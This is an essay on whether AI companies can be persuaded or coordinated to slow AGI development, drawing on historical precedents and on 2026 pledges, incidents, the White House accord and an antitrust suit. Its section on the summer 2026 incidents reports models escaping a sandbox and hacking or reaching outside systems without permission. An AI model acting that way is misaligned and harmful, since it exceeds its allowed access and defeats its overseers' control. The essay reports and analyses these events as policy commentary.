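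Many employees will soon have more money than they need. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic staff, including many soon-to-be billionaires, were looking for ways to give money away. Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. This weakens the selfish motive to keep the share price up, but people who plan to fund good causes with their shares may feel an even stronger duty to do so.

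Employees' leverage also depends on how much the company needs them. In 2023, OpenAI could not have trained its next model without the people who threatened to leave. Since then, models have taken over most of the coding, at least at Anthropic. If they also take over the judgment that researchers still supply, a walkout will disrupt a company less each year. If employees wait until the danger is obvious before refusing to work, the company may by then be able to carry on without them.

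## Whether industries have given up profitable technologies before

No frontier company has yet stopped building more capable models, so evidence that one might has to come from other fields, where both sides can easily find examples. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* cites a monastery near Venice that had good reason to hate the printing press because it earned its income from hand-copied books. Morrison (2025) argues the opposite, citing thalidomide, asbestos and leaded gasoline, which governments eventually banned. But companies sold leaded gasoline for about a century before the last country gave it up in 2021.

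Successful restraint is also easy to forget, because people remember the weapons that were built and tend to assume that the others would never have worked. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of abandoned projects, including a Soviet internet, a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered.

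Nobody has a list of every technology that people were seriously tempted to build, so the cases below can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds or how likely AI companies are to stop. They are more useful for learning what made restraint easier or harder.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1975

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after consulting other scientists, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Within two years, a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms.

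In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. No law required anyone to comply, but Berg recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone did.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. James Watson, who had signed the original request for the moratorium, was by then calling for it to end. The day after the vote, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the conference's rules for laboratories with federal funding.

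This is the best example of an appeal working without a change in the law, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The scientists gave up a few months of work on a few experiments and could do other research in the meantime. Many also relied on public grants, so the government could easily impose rules on them later. Lawyers at Asilomar described how a laboratory accident could lead to lawsuits and regulation, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

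Hardly any industry existed to oppose them. Two scientists central to the work, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, applied for a patent in 1974, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, but products were years away. Berg doubts that a similar conference could settle today's disputes, partly because "economic self-interest" now plays a larger role.

Scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. A permanent ban in 1974 would have blocked many valuable medicines to prevent a danger that turned out to be very small. The short pause did little harm and gave people time to write rules while they were still unsure of the danger.

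### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase them out. DuPont later described this decision as voluntary, unilateral and based on the science.

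That account leaves out that DuPont itself decided when its promise applied, and that for more than a decade it found the evidence inadequate. When new models in the early 1980s predicted less damage, it stopped funding work on substitutes, according to Smith (1998). British scientists then reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By September 1986, DuPont supported worldwide limits on CFCs, though it still saw no immediate danger from current emissions.

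The threat of regulation had grown too. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that a senior DuPont scientist thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States, whereas a treaty would restrict its rivals as well. An American ban on most CFC spray cans had already cost it a third of its CFC business, while European companies kept selling the chemicals for sprays.

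DuPont also stood to make money from a ban. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s, but these would cost five to ten times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. CFCs had become barely profitable. If governments restricted them, customers would have to buy the substitutes, which only a few large companies knew how to make.

Even so, new evidence helped persuade DuPont to stop making CFCs. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would cut CFC production by half. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman said the company had no intention of stopping production, although three senators had reminded it of its promise. Then an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over some densely populated areas, and about a week later DuPont said it would stop, according to the Los Angeles Times article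 *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988).

The panel's report probably led DuPont to go from accepting a 50% cut in CFCs to planning a complete phaseout. But DuPont had already accepted a treaty and was planning to sell the replacements, and its managers knew that the findings would soon lead to stricter rules. The company was still making some CFCs in 1995, with the US government's approval.

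*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), a working paper, disputes the common claim that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because good substitutes already existed. It compares CFC substitutes with chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the other chemicals. DuPont had promising molecules before 1987, but in 1988 it still expected to need at least five years to replace CFCs in refrigeration, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish that work.

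### Cigarettes

Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes were addictive and caused cancer but kept selling them. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 strategy document, written for a large British tobacco company, that shows the industry knew its voluntary agreements on marketing and labels did not work. Companies promoted these agreements to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments.

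Lawsuits had more effect on tobacco companies than appeals to their leaders. In October 1997, after heavy legal losses, Philip Morris conceded that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. A year later, it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, or about $8 billion a year. They could recover much of that by raising prices, and they still sell cigarettes.

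The tobacco industry seemed to have a substitute for regular cigarettes. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help it develop a less hazardous cigarette. Companies sold "light" cigarettes as a healthier choice, a claim smokers couldn't test for themselves. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had marketed these cigarettes falsely to keep people smoking, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

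The tobacco industry is strong evidence that leaders don't give up their main product just because they know it is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about AI leaders, who can't escape their product's dangers as easily as a tobacco executive can avoid smoking.

### Human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and many other countries also banned it. The US Congress never did, though several states have. Independent scientists have never verified the birth of a cloned child.

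*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) counts cloning among the technologies that society has held back, even though many skilled fertility clinics could attempt it and one working in secret might escape notice for years. The paper suggests that society could slow AGI in a similar way.

But few people had much to gain from cloning humans. It took 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, so a clinic would have had to risk many miscarriages and sick children. Most infertile couples could use in vitro fertilization or donated eggs instead. A country would also gain no advantage over its rivals by cloning people first, so countries did not race to do it.

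In the related case of gene editing, one person ignored a widely held norm. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The world learned about the experiment only after the twins were born, but his breaking the norm didn't endanger everyone else or force other scientists to copy him.

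Cloning also never had an industry to defend it. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. If AGI doesn't exist yet, halting it would partly mean preventing an innovation, but the companies trying to build it already have customers, shareholders and lobbyists.

### How AGI compares

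| Case | Did an appeal alone work? | Was there a profitable substitute? | How many had to agree? | Could others see cheating? | What did stopping cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Yes, for seven months | Scientists could do other research | A small international field | Usually, because scientists publish their results | A few months of some experiments |
| CFCs | No | Yes, once the treaty created a market | Fewer than six major producers, and many governments | Fairly well, from production records and air samples | About 2% of DuPont's sales |
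| Cigarettes | No | No, since "light" cigarettes were not safe | A few large companies | Poorly, since companies kept their research secret | Nearly the whole business, so nobody stopped |
| Human cloning | Unclear, because bans soon followed | Fertility treatment, for most customers | Every capable clinic | Often only after a birth | Very little |
| AGI | Not so far | Perhaps narrower AI | A few frontier companies at first, and their governments | Partly | Most of a frontier company's value |

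The biggest difference between AGI and CFCs is how much money is at stake. DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in less than four days, or in about nine days after adjusting for inflation. In this respect, frontier AI companies are much more like tobacco companies than CFC makers.

Some technologies with even larger benefits have gone unused. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. But the benefits would be spread across the world, so a company that paid for the project could collect little of them. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show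 people resisting strong temptation. A company selling AGI, by contrast, could charge every customer.

Cheating may also do far more harm with AGI than with CFCs. If one country secretly makes 1% of the CFCs the world used to make, it does roughly 1% of the damage, which gives other countries time to respond. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that someone was producing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A single AGI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a rule could fail even if almost everyone obeyed it.

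DuPont agreed to phase out CFCs completely after scientists had measured damage to the ozone layer, and the layer could still recover. If the danger from AGI is loss of control, it may be too late for anyone to stop it by the time the evidence is equally clear.

Halting AGI development would be easier in one respect than giving up most of these technologies. Frontier training runs take so much money and computing power that, as Keep the Future Human observes, "there is a sense in which not doing them is easy". Ending CFC production meant finding another way to keep food cold, but an AI company can cancel a training run and continue selling the models it has.

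These cases show that not every valuable technology gets built as soon as possible. They are much weaker evidence that business leaders can be persuaded to stop. The gene-splicing scientists complied with an appeal for seven months and lost little by doing so, and DuPont gave up a minor product when it saw a better business in the replacement. No company in these cases gave up its main source of income because someone convinced its leaders that the product was dangerous.

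### Narrower AI as the substitute

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses the switch from CFCs to safer chemicals as a precedent for AI. It proposes an international body to control the most advanced AI, while companies could still build systems for particular tasks, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud. *Keep the Future Human* would let companies build more, including powerful systems, but recommends against combining all three of high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

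Even if narrower AI provided many of AGI's benefits, it would be a poor commercial substitute for it. Refrigerator buyers don't care which chemical is inside, and the chemical is such a small part of the price that even a tenfold increase in its cost hardly matters. But employers who want to replace workers want a system that can handle unfamiliar tasks without supervision, and a law that removed that ability would remove much of the system's value to them.

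It may also be hard to keep a substitute narrow. Many specialized AI products are general models with extra training or instructions, so the company selling them still has to build the general model. Developers can avoid this by training a system only for its task, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. But even a narrow system can be dangerous. An AI that was good only at AI research could contribute more to recursive self-improvement than a general chatbot. Regulators would have to test what a system can do, or companies could use "narrow AI" as a misleading safety label, as tobacco companies did with "light" cigarettes.

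A binding limit on AGI may be possible even though there is no good substitute today. If Dugoua is right about CFCs, the limit itself could push companies to develop better specialized systems, because they would need other uses for their researchers and money. It would help if some companies expected to gain from the change. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such companies and forming coalitions of "the green and the greedy", as environmental groups did with DuPont.

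Alphabet is a plausible candidate to change sides as DuPont did, since it earns most of its money from advertising. It might do well in a market where nobody could sell AGI and customers paid for systems like AlphaFold instead. But DuPont changed sides when CFCs were barely making money, while Alphabet is still investing heavily in general models because it expects them to become much more profitable.

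## How AI company leaders have answered calls to stop

DuPont kept making CFCs for more than a decade after promising to stop if the evidence warranted it. Frontier AI companies have had much less time, since the first prominent request for them to stop training more powerful models came in March 2023. Most of what their leaders have done in response dates from the second half of 2026.

### The pause letter of March 2023

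On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. In it, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

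The signatories based part of their case on a statement OpenAI had published a month earlier. The company had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for leading developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories said that point had come.

No frontier company paused. In April, Altman agreed that caution was needed but said the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. He also said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. This was roughly what the letter had asked for, but OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, and he didn't present it as a concession. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, doubted that a pause could work without governments. By May, Google was training Gemini, which it announced in December as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks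 before the letter, and xAI released its first model that November.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis ignored the request for a pause. About ten weeks after it was made, at the end of May, they all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement endorsed the main reason for requesting a pause but didn't ask anyone to stop.

In September 2026, Amodei defended that position by comparing the study of alignment on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair argument against a six-month pause in 2023, but not against promising to pause later, as Anthropic did in September 2023.

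### Promises to stop, and their revisions

Anthropic made its promise in the first version of its scaling policy, and other companies soon made promises of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, agreed to set a level of risk they considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

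| Promise | When the company would stop | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-minded rival came close to AGI first | OpenAI left it out of its principles of April 2026 |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability | The February 2026 version promised a delay only if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, Time reported |
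| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | A model still posed a "critical" risk after OpenAI applied its safeguards | Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A model's risks exceeded the company's own limit | Each company sets its limit and judges whether it has crossed it |

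All three revisions made it easier to continue development. Anthropic and OpenAI each justified theirs by citing what competitors might do, but a promise to stop matters most under that kind of pressure. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed its stricter security, Anthropic also made a smaller change that narrowed the range of insiders the security had to protect against.

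In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have prevented the company from developing such a model further unless its safeguards lowered the risk. OpenAI presumably thinks they do, but its own framework leaves that judgment to the company.

### The hunger strikes and the superintelligence statement

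In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for about a month, calling on the company to stop building more powerful AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind with a milder demand. They asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major companies did the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet after about two.

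Neither company did what the strikers asked. Four months later, Hassabis told an interviewer that he would support a pause if everyone else paused, which was close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted him to say. There is no sign that they influenced him. His answer didn't commit DeepMind to anything, but he still hadn't given it while they were on hunger strike outside its office. Executives may be reluctant to reward a hunger strike for fear of encouraging more.

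The Future of Life Institute tried again on October 22, 2025, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, but no chief executive of a frontier company.

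Six days later, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He had probably planned this before the statement appeared, and it evidently didn't make him reconsider. By then the campaigners were mainly asking for a law, so the executives' silence is weaker evidence than their refusal to pause in 2023, when the letter asked them to act themselves.

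### The incidents of summer 2026

Leaders responded differently after their own models caused trouble. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and about a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also reached real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI went further in August, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a model.

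This is the closest a frontier company has come to halting unilaterally, and it happened before the public appeals of September. The halt didn't last, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November. Yicai reported that in a post on November 30, OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September, at what it called a real competitive cost. That may have been a second pause or a continuation of the first.

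*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a late September New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, it gives an unusually clean comparison, because the same company ignored an argument about a danger and then paused training when something similar happened.

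### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on Tuesday, September 8, that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon argued that the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

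Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied the next day that Coxon was right. He thought the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence. A year earlier, a Google DeepMind researcher had warned that staff who spoke this openly would lose influence. Hubinger's reply reached a very large audience, and three days later his chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

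### The endorsements of September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

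Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not directly slow development but would help outsiders check any later promise to slow down. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and said similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leaders answered within hours. At about 11 a.m., Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote more cautiously that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct". Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the letter of March 2023.

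None of these leaders had agreed to stop. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a post in which its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported international rules for deciding when development should "slow or stop".

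ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman also accepted the first step, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea", and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He went somewhat further than Amodei, who thought some forms of coordination would need government support.

Zuckerberg and Trump both opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

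### OpenAI's postponed listing

On the same Saturday, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He gave the interview on Friday, so he can't have been reacting to Amodei's published essay, although the two men may have known each other's plans.

Private companies don't have to worry about a daily share price, which may make an expensive safety decision easier. But postponing a listing doesn't delay a training run, and OpenAI had plenty of other investors. Basu noted that by the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Curry (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that the postponement also gave Anthropic more room for its own listing. Anthropic went ahead with that listing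 in November.

### The White House accord

Trump called the leaders to the White House on September 29, where six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company should have:

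1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that it doesn't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

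The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The voluntary accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

These controls might well have caught some of the summer's problems. OpenAI's staff had reportedly warned its executives, and under the accord someone outside management would be responsible for following up on such warnings. That person's independence would depend on the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director on the committee.

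None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, and the accord has no threshold at which a company must stop. That probably explains why Zuckerberg could sign it two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". OpenAI launched products the same day that were meant to work more independently, including a new personal assistant.

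### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic's measures of November 30 went beyond the accord. The company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, adopted the 14-day wait and had begun working with embedded evaluators. It also moved 100-odd employees to safety projects. According to Rojas, they came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models.

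ABC News reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company said no particular incident prompted the delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic held back a model because its safeguards weren't good enough, much as its scaling policy originally promised. But it applied a standard that it had just adopted and can lower again.

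*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the same day. OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques improved, and wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control over the future. This is a stronger statement than anything in Amodei's essays, but OpenAI didn't accompany it with a delay like Anthropic's. Altman also took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The Information expected OpenAI to find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier company to agree on a method to be even harder.

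Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called, do not appear to have delayed any training. Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing in September, but the only joint commitment their companies have made since is the accord. Zuckerberg had not endorsed pacing, and Meta's position in December was much the same as Google's and SpaceXAI's.

### How much time the delays buy

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A training run delayed until January can use what researchers learn in November and December, so it should produce a better AI model than one that started on time.

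The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to each new model, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would matter even more. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

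Anthropic, however, mainly wanted time to improve its alignment and security, rather than to delay capabilities. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, Yicai reported. A hundred extra people working for six weeks do about twelve person-years of work, which could be very useful for securing the next model even if overall AI progress hardly slows.

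Whether this is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could help greatly, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, even a long series of six-week delays by Anthropic would fall far short.

### What moved the leaders

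The basic argument for slowing down hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, so it can't explain the change in behavior by itself. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. Both were new evidence of a danger he had accepted in principle for years.

OpenAI's behavior supports the view that incidents matter most. It paused training in August, three weeks before Coxon resigned and even longer before Amodei published his essay. But an incident isn't always enough, since Meta also disclosed one that summer, when a model reached beyond its test environment, and Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown. This may be because he is more optimistic about AI, or because Meta was behind and a company that is behind has more to lose from a rule that keeps companies in their current positions.

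Employees probably influenced the timing. Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, and he published his essay four days after Coxon's resignation embarrassed his company in front of 100 million people. He doesn't mention Coxon among his reasons. He presumably spent more than four days on a 3,800-word essay with a three-step plan, so Coxon's warning may have led him to publish it sooner without being the reason he wrote it.

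Politics is the hardest influence to separate from the others. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The midterm elections were 51 days away, data centers were unpopular, Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, and lawmakers were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI.

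On September 29, the president told the companies to police themselves, which should have eased any fear of a new law. Anthropic still delayed its next model two months later. But Democrats had won both chambers of Congress by then, so the companies still faced the threat of a law. The November measures are therefore consistent with real concern about AI, fear of Congress, or both.

Competition limited how far the leaders were willing to go. In September, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those of authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He also thought a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Any delay from the steps Anthropic has taken alone is no longer than the few months that usually separate American frontier companies.

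### Whether they meant it

On September 12, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick for the election season.

That test is too simple. In a Stag Hunt, a leader may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, because a company that slows down alone loses more and achieves less. So even if Anthropic had done nothing, that wouldn't have shown that Amodei was lying. Anthropic did slow down a little without waiting for the government, and OpenAI says that it paused in September. Sacks seems to have been satisfied much sooner. After the accord, he announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, although they hadn't agreed to slow down.

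In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, and thinks it is good that Amodei says so. But he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and that the industry therefore can't restrain itself. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone lying. His main evidence is that Amodei did not postpone Anthropic's listing.

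Altman postponed OpenAI's listing and gave safety as the reason, yet OpenAI's executives are the ones who reportedly ignored internal warnings. The timing of a listing is therefore a poor measure of how careful a company is. Karpf's broader point is stronger, and Amodei has partly conceded it by asking for laws that would bind Anthropic too. He and Karpf now disagree mostly about how much the companies should shape those laws.

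Anthropic's defenders can point to what it has given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that the November announcement was more than a delay, because moving so many researchers from capabilities to safety is also a sacrifice. Mowshowitz is less impressed by the company's record. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see.

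The November delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been if it had hurt Anthropic. The company had plenty of money from its listing, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Whatever caused the rise, investors clearly didn't punish the company. An executive who cared only about Anthropic's reputation could have made the same announcement.

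January will be a harder test because extending the delay would hurt Anthropic more, particularly if OpenAI or Google releases a better model in the meantime, and because Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has met the standard.

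## Whether rivals can agree and keep to it

Even if the posts of September 12 were sincere and Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all want to slow down together, they would still need legal permission to make a deal, a measurable limit, a way to catch anyone who breaks it, and a way to deal with companies that don't sign. By December 2026 they had made some progress on detecting violations and very little on the rest.

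### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. An agreement between four AI companies to improve their models more slowly looks a lot like limiting output, because customers would get worse products than they would if the companies competed.

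A good motive does little to protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because competitors can't argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is bad for the public. Frontier companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making almost the same argument.

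In 1969 the Justice Department also sued American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. They had been holding back a technology that protected people, so the case helps explain why lawyers are suspicious when competitors agree on how fast to innovate.

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, which leaders call pointless. They say they would accept a joint slowdown, but an agreement between rivals to slow down could violate antitrust law.

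### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, and want an injunction and triple damages for paying subscribers across the country. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

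The subscribers don't claim the safety concerns are fake. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

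To win, the subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement, and saying "Dario is right" doesn't commit anyone to act. The companies' private contacts may be better evidence. The subscribers allege that a working group has met regularly since July, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed on September 15 that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Whether those contacts amount to an illegal agreement depends on what the companies discussed.

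The plaintiffs must also prove harm. They argue that a subscriber who pays the same price for a model that improves more slowly is being overcharged. But Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they concede the effect hasn't yet shown up in any product.

The companies could probably afford the damages. Suppose 50 million Americans pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 10% less. The harm would be $1.2 billion a year, which antitrust law would triple to $3.6 billion, or less than three weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Business customers spend far more and could bring a larger claim. An injunction would matter more to anyone who wants a slowdown, because it would end the agreement.

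By October 3, the subscribers' lawyers had served all four companies, whose responses were due in mid-October. Levine reported that no judge had yet certified the class and that the first case conference was set for December 23.

The lawsuit gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A promise that named a limit, a start date and the companies it covered would reassure a worried rival much more, but it would also give the subscribers much better evidence.

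### Waivers and guidance

Amodei wrote in September that the government needn't take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. They could both be right, depending on the kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share methods for monitoring agents or develop a common test without a waiver, but jointly limiting how fast their models improve is much riskier.

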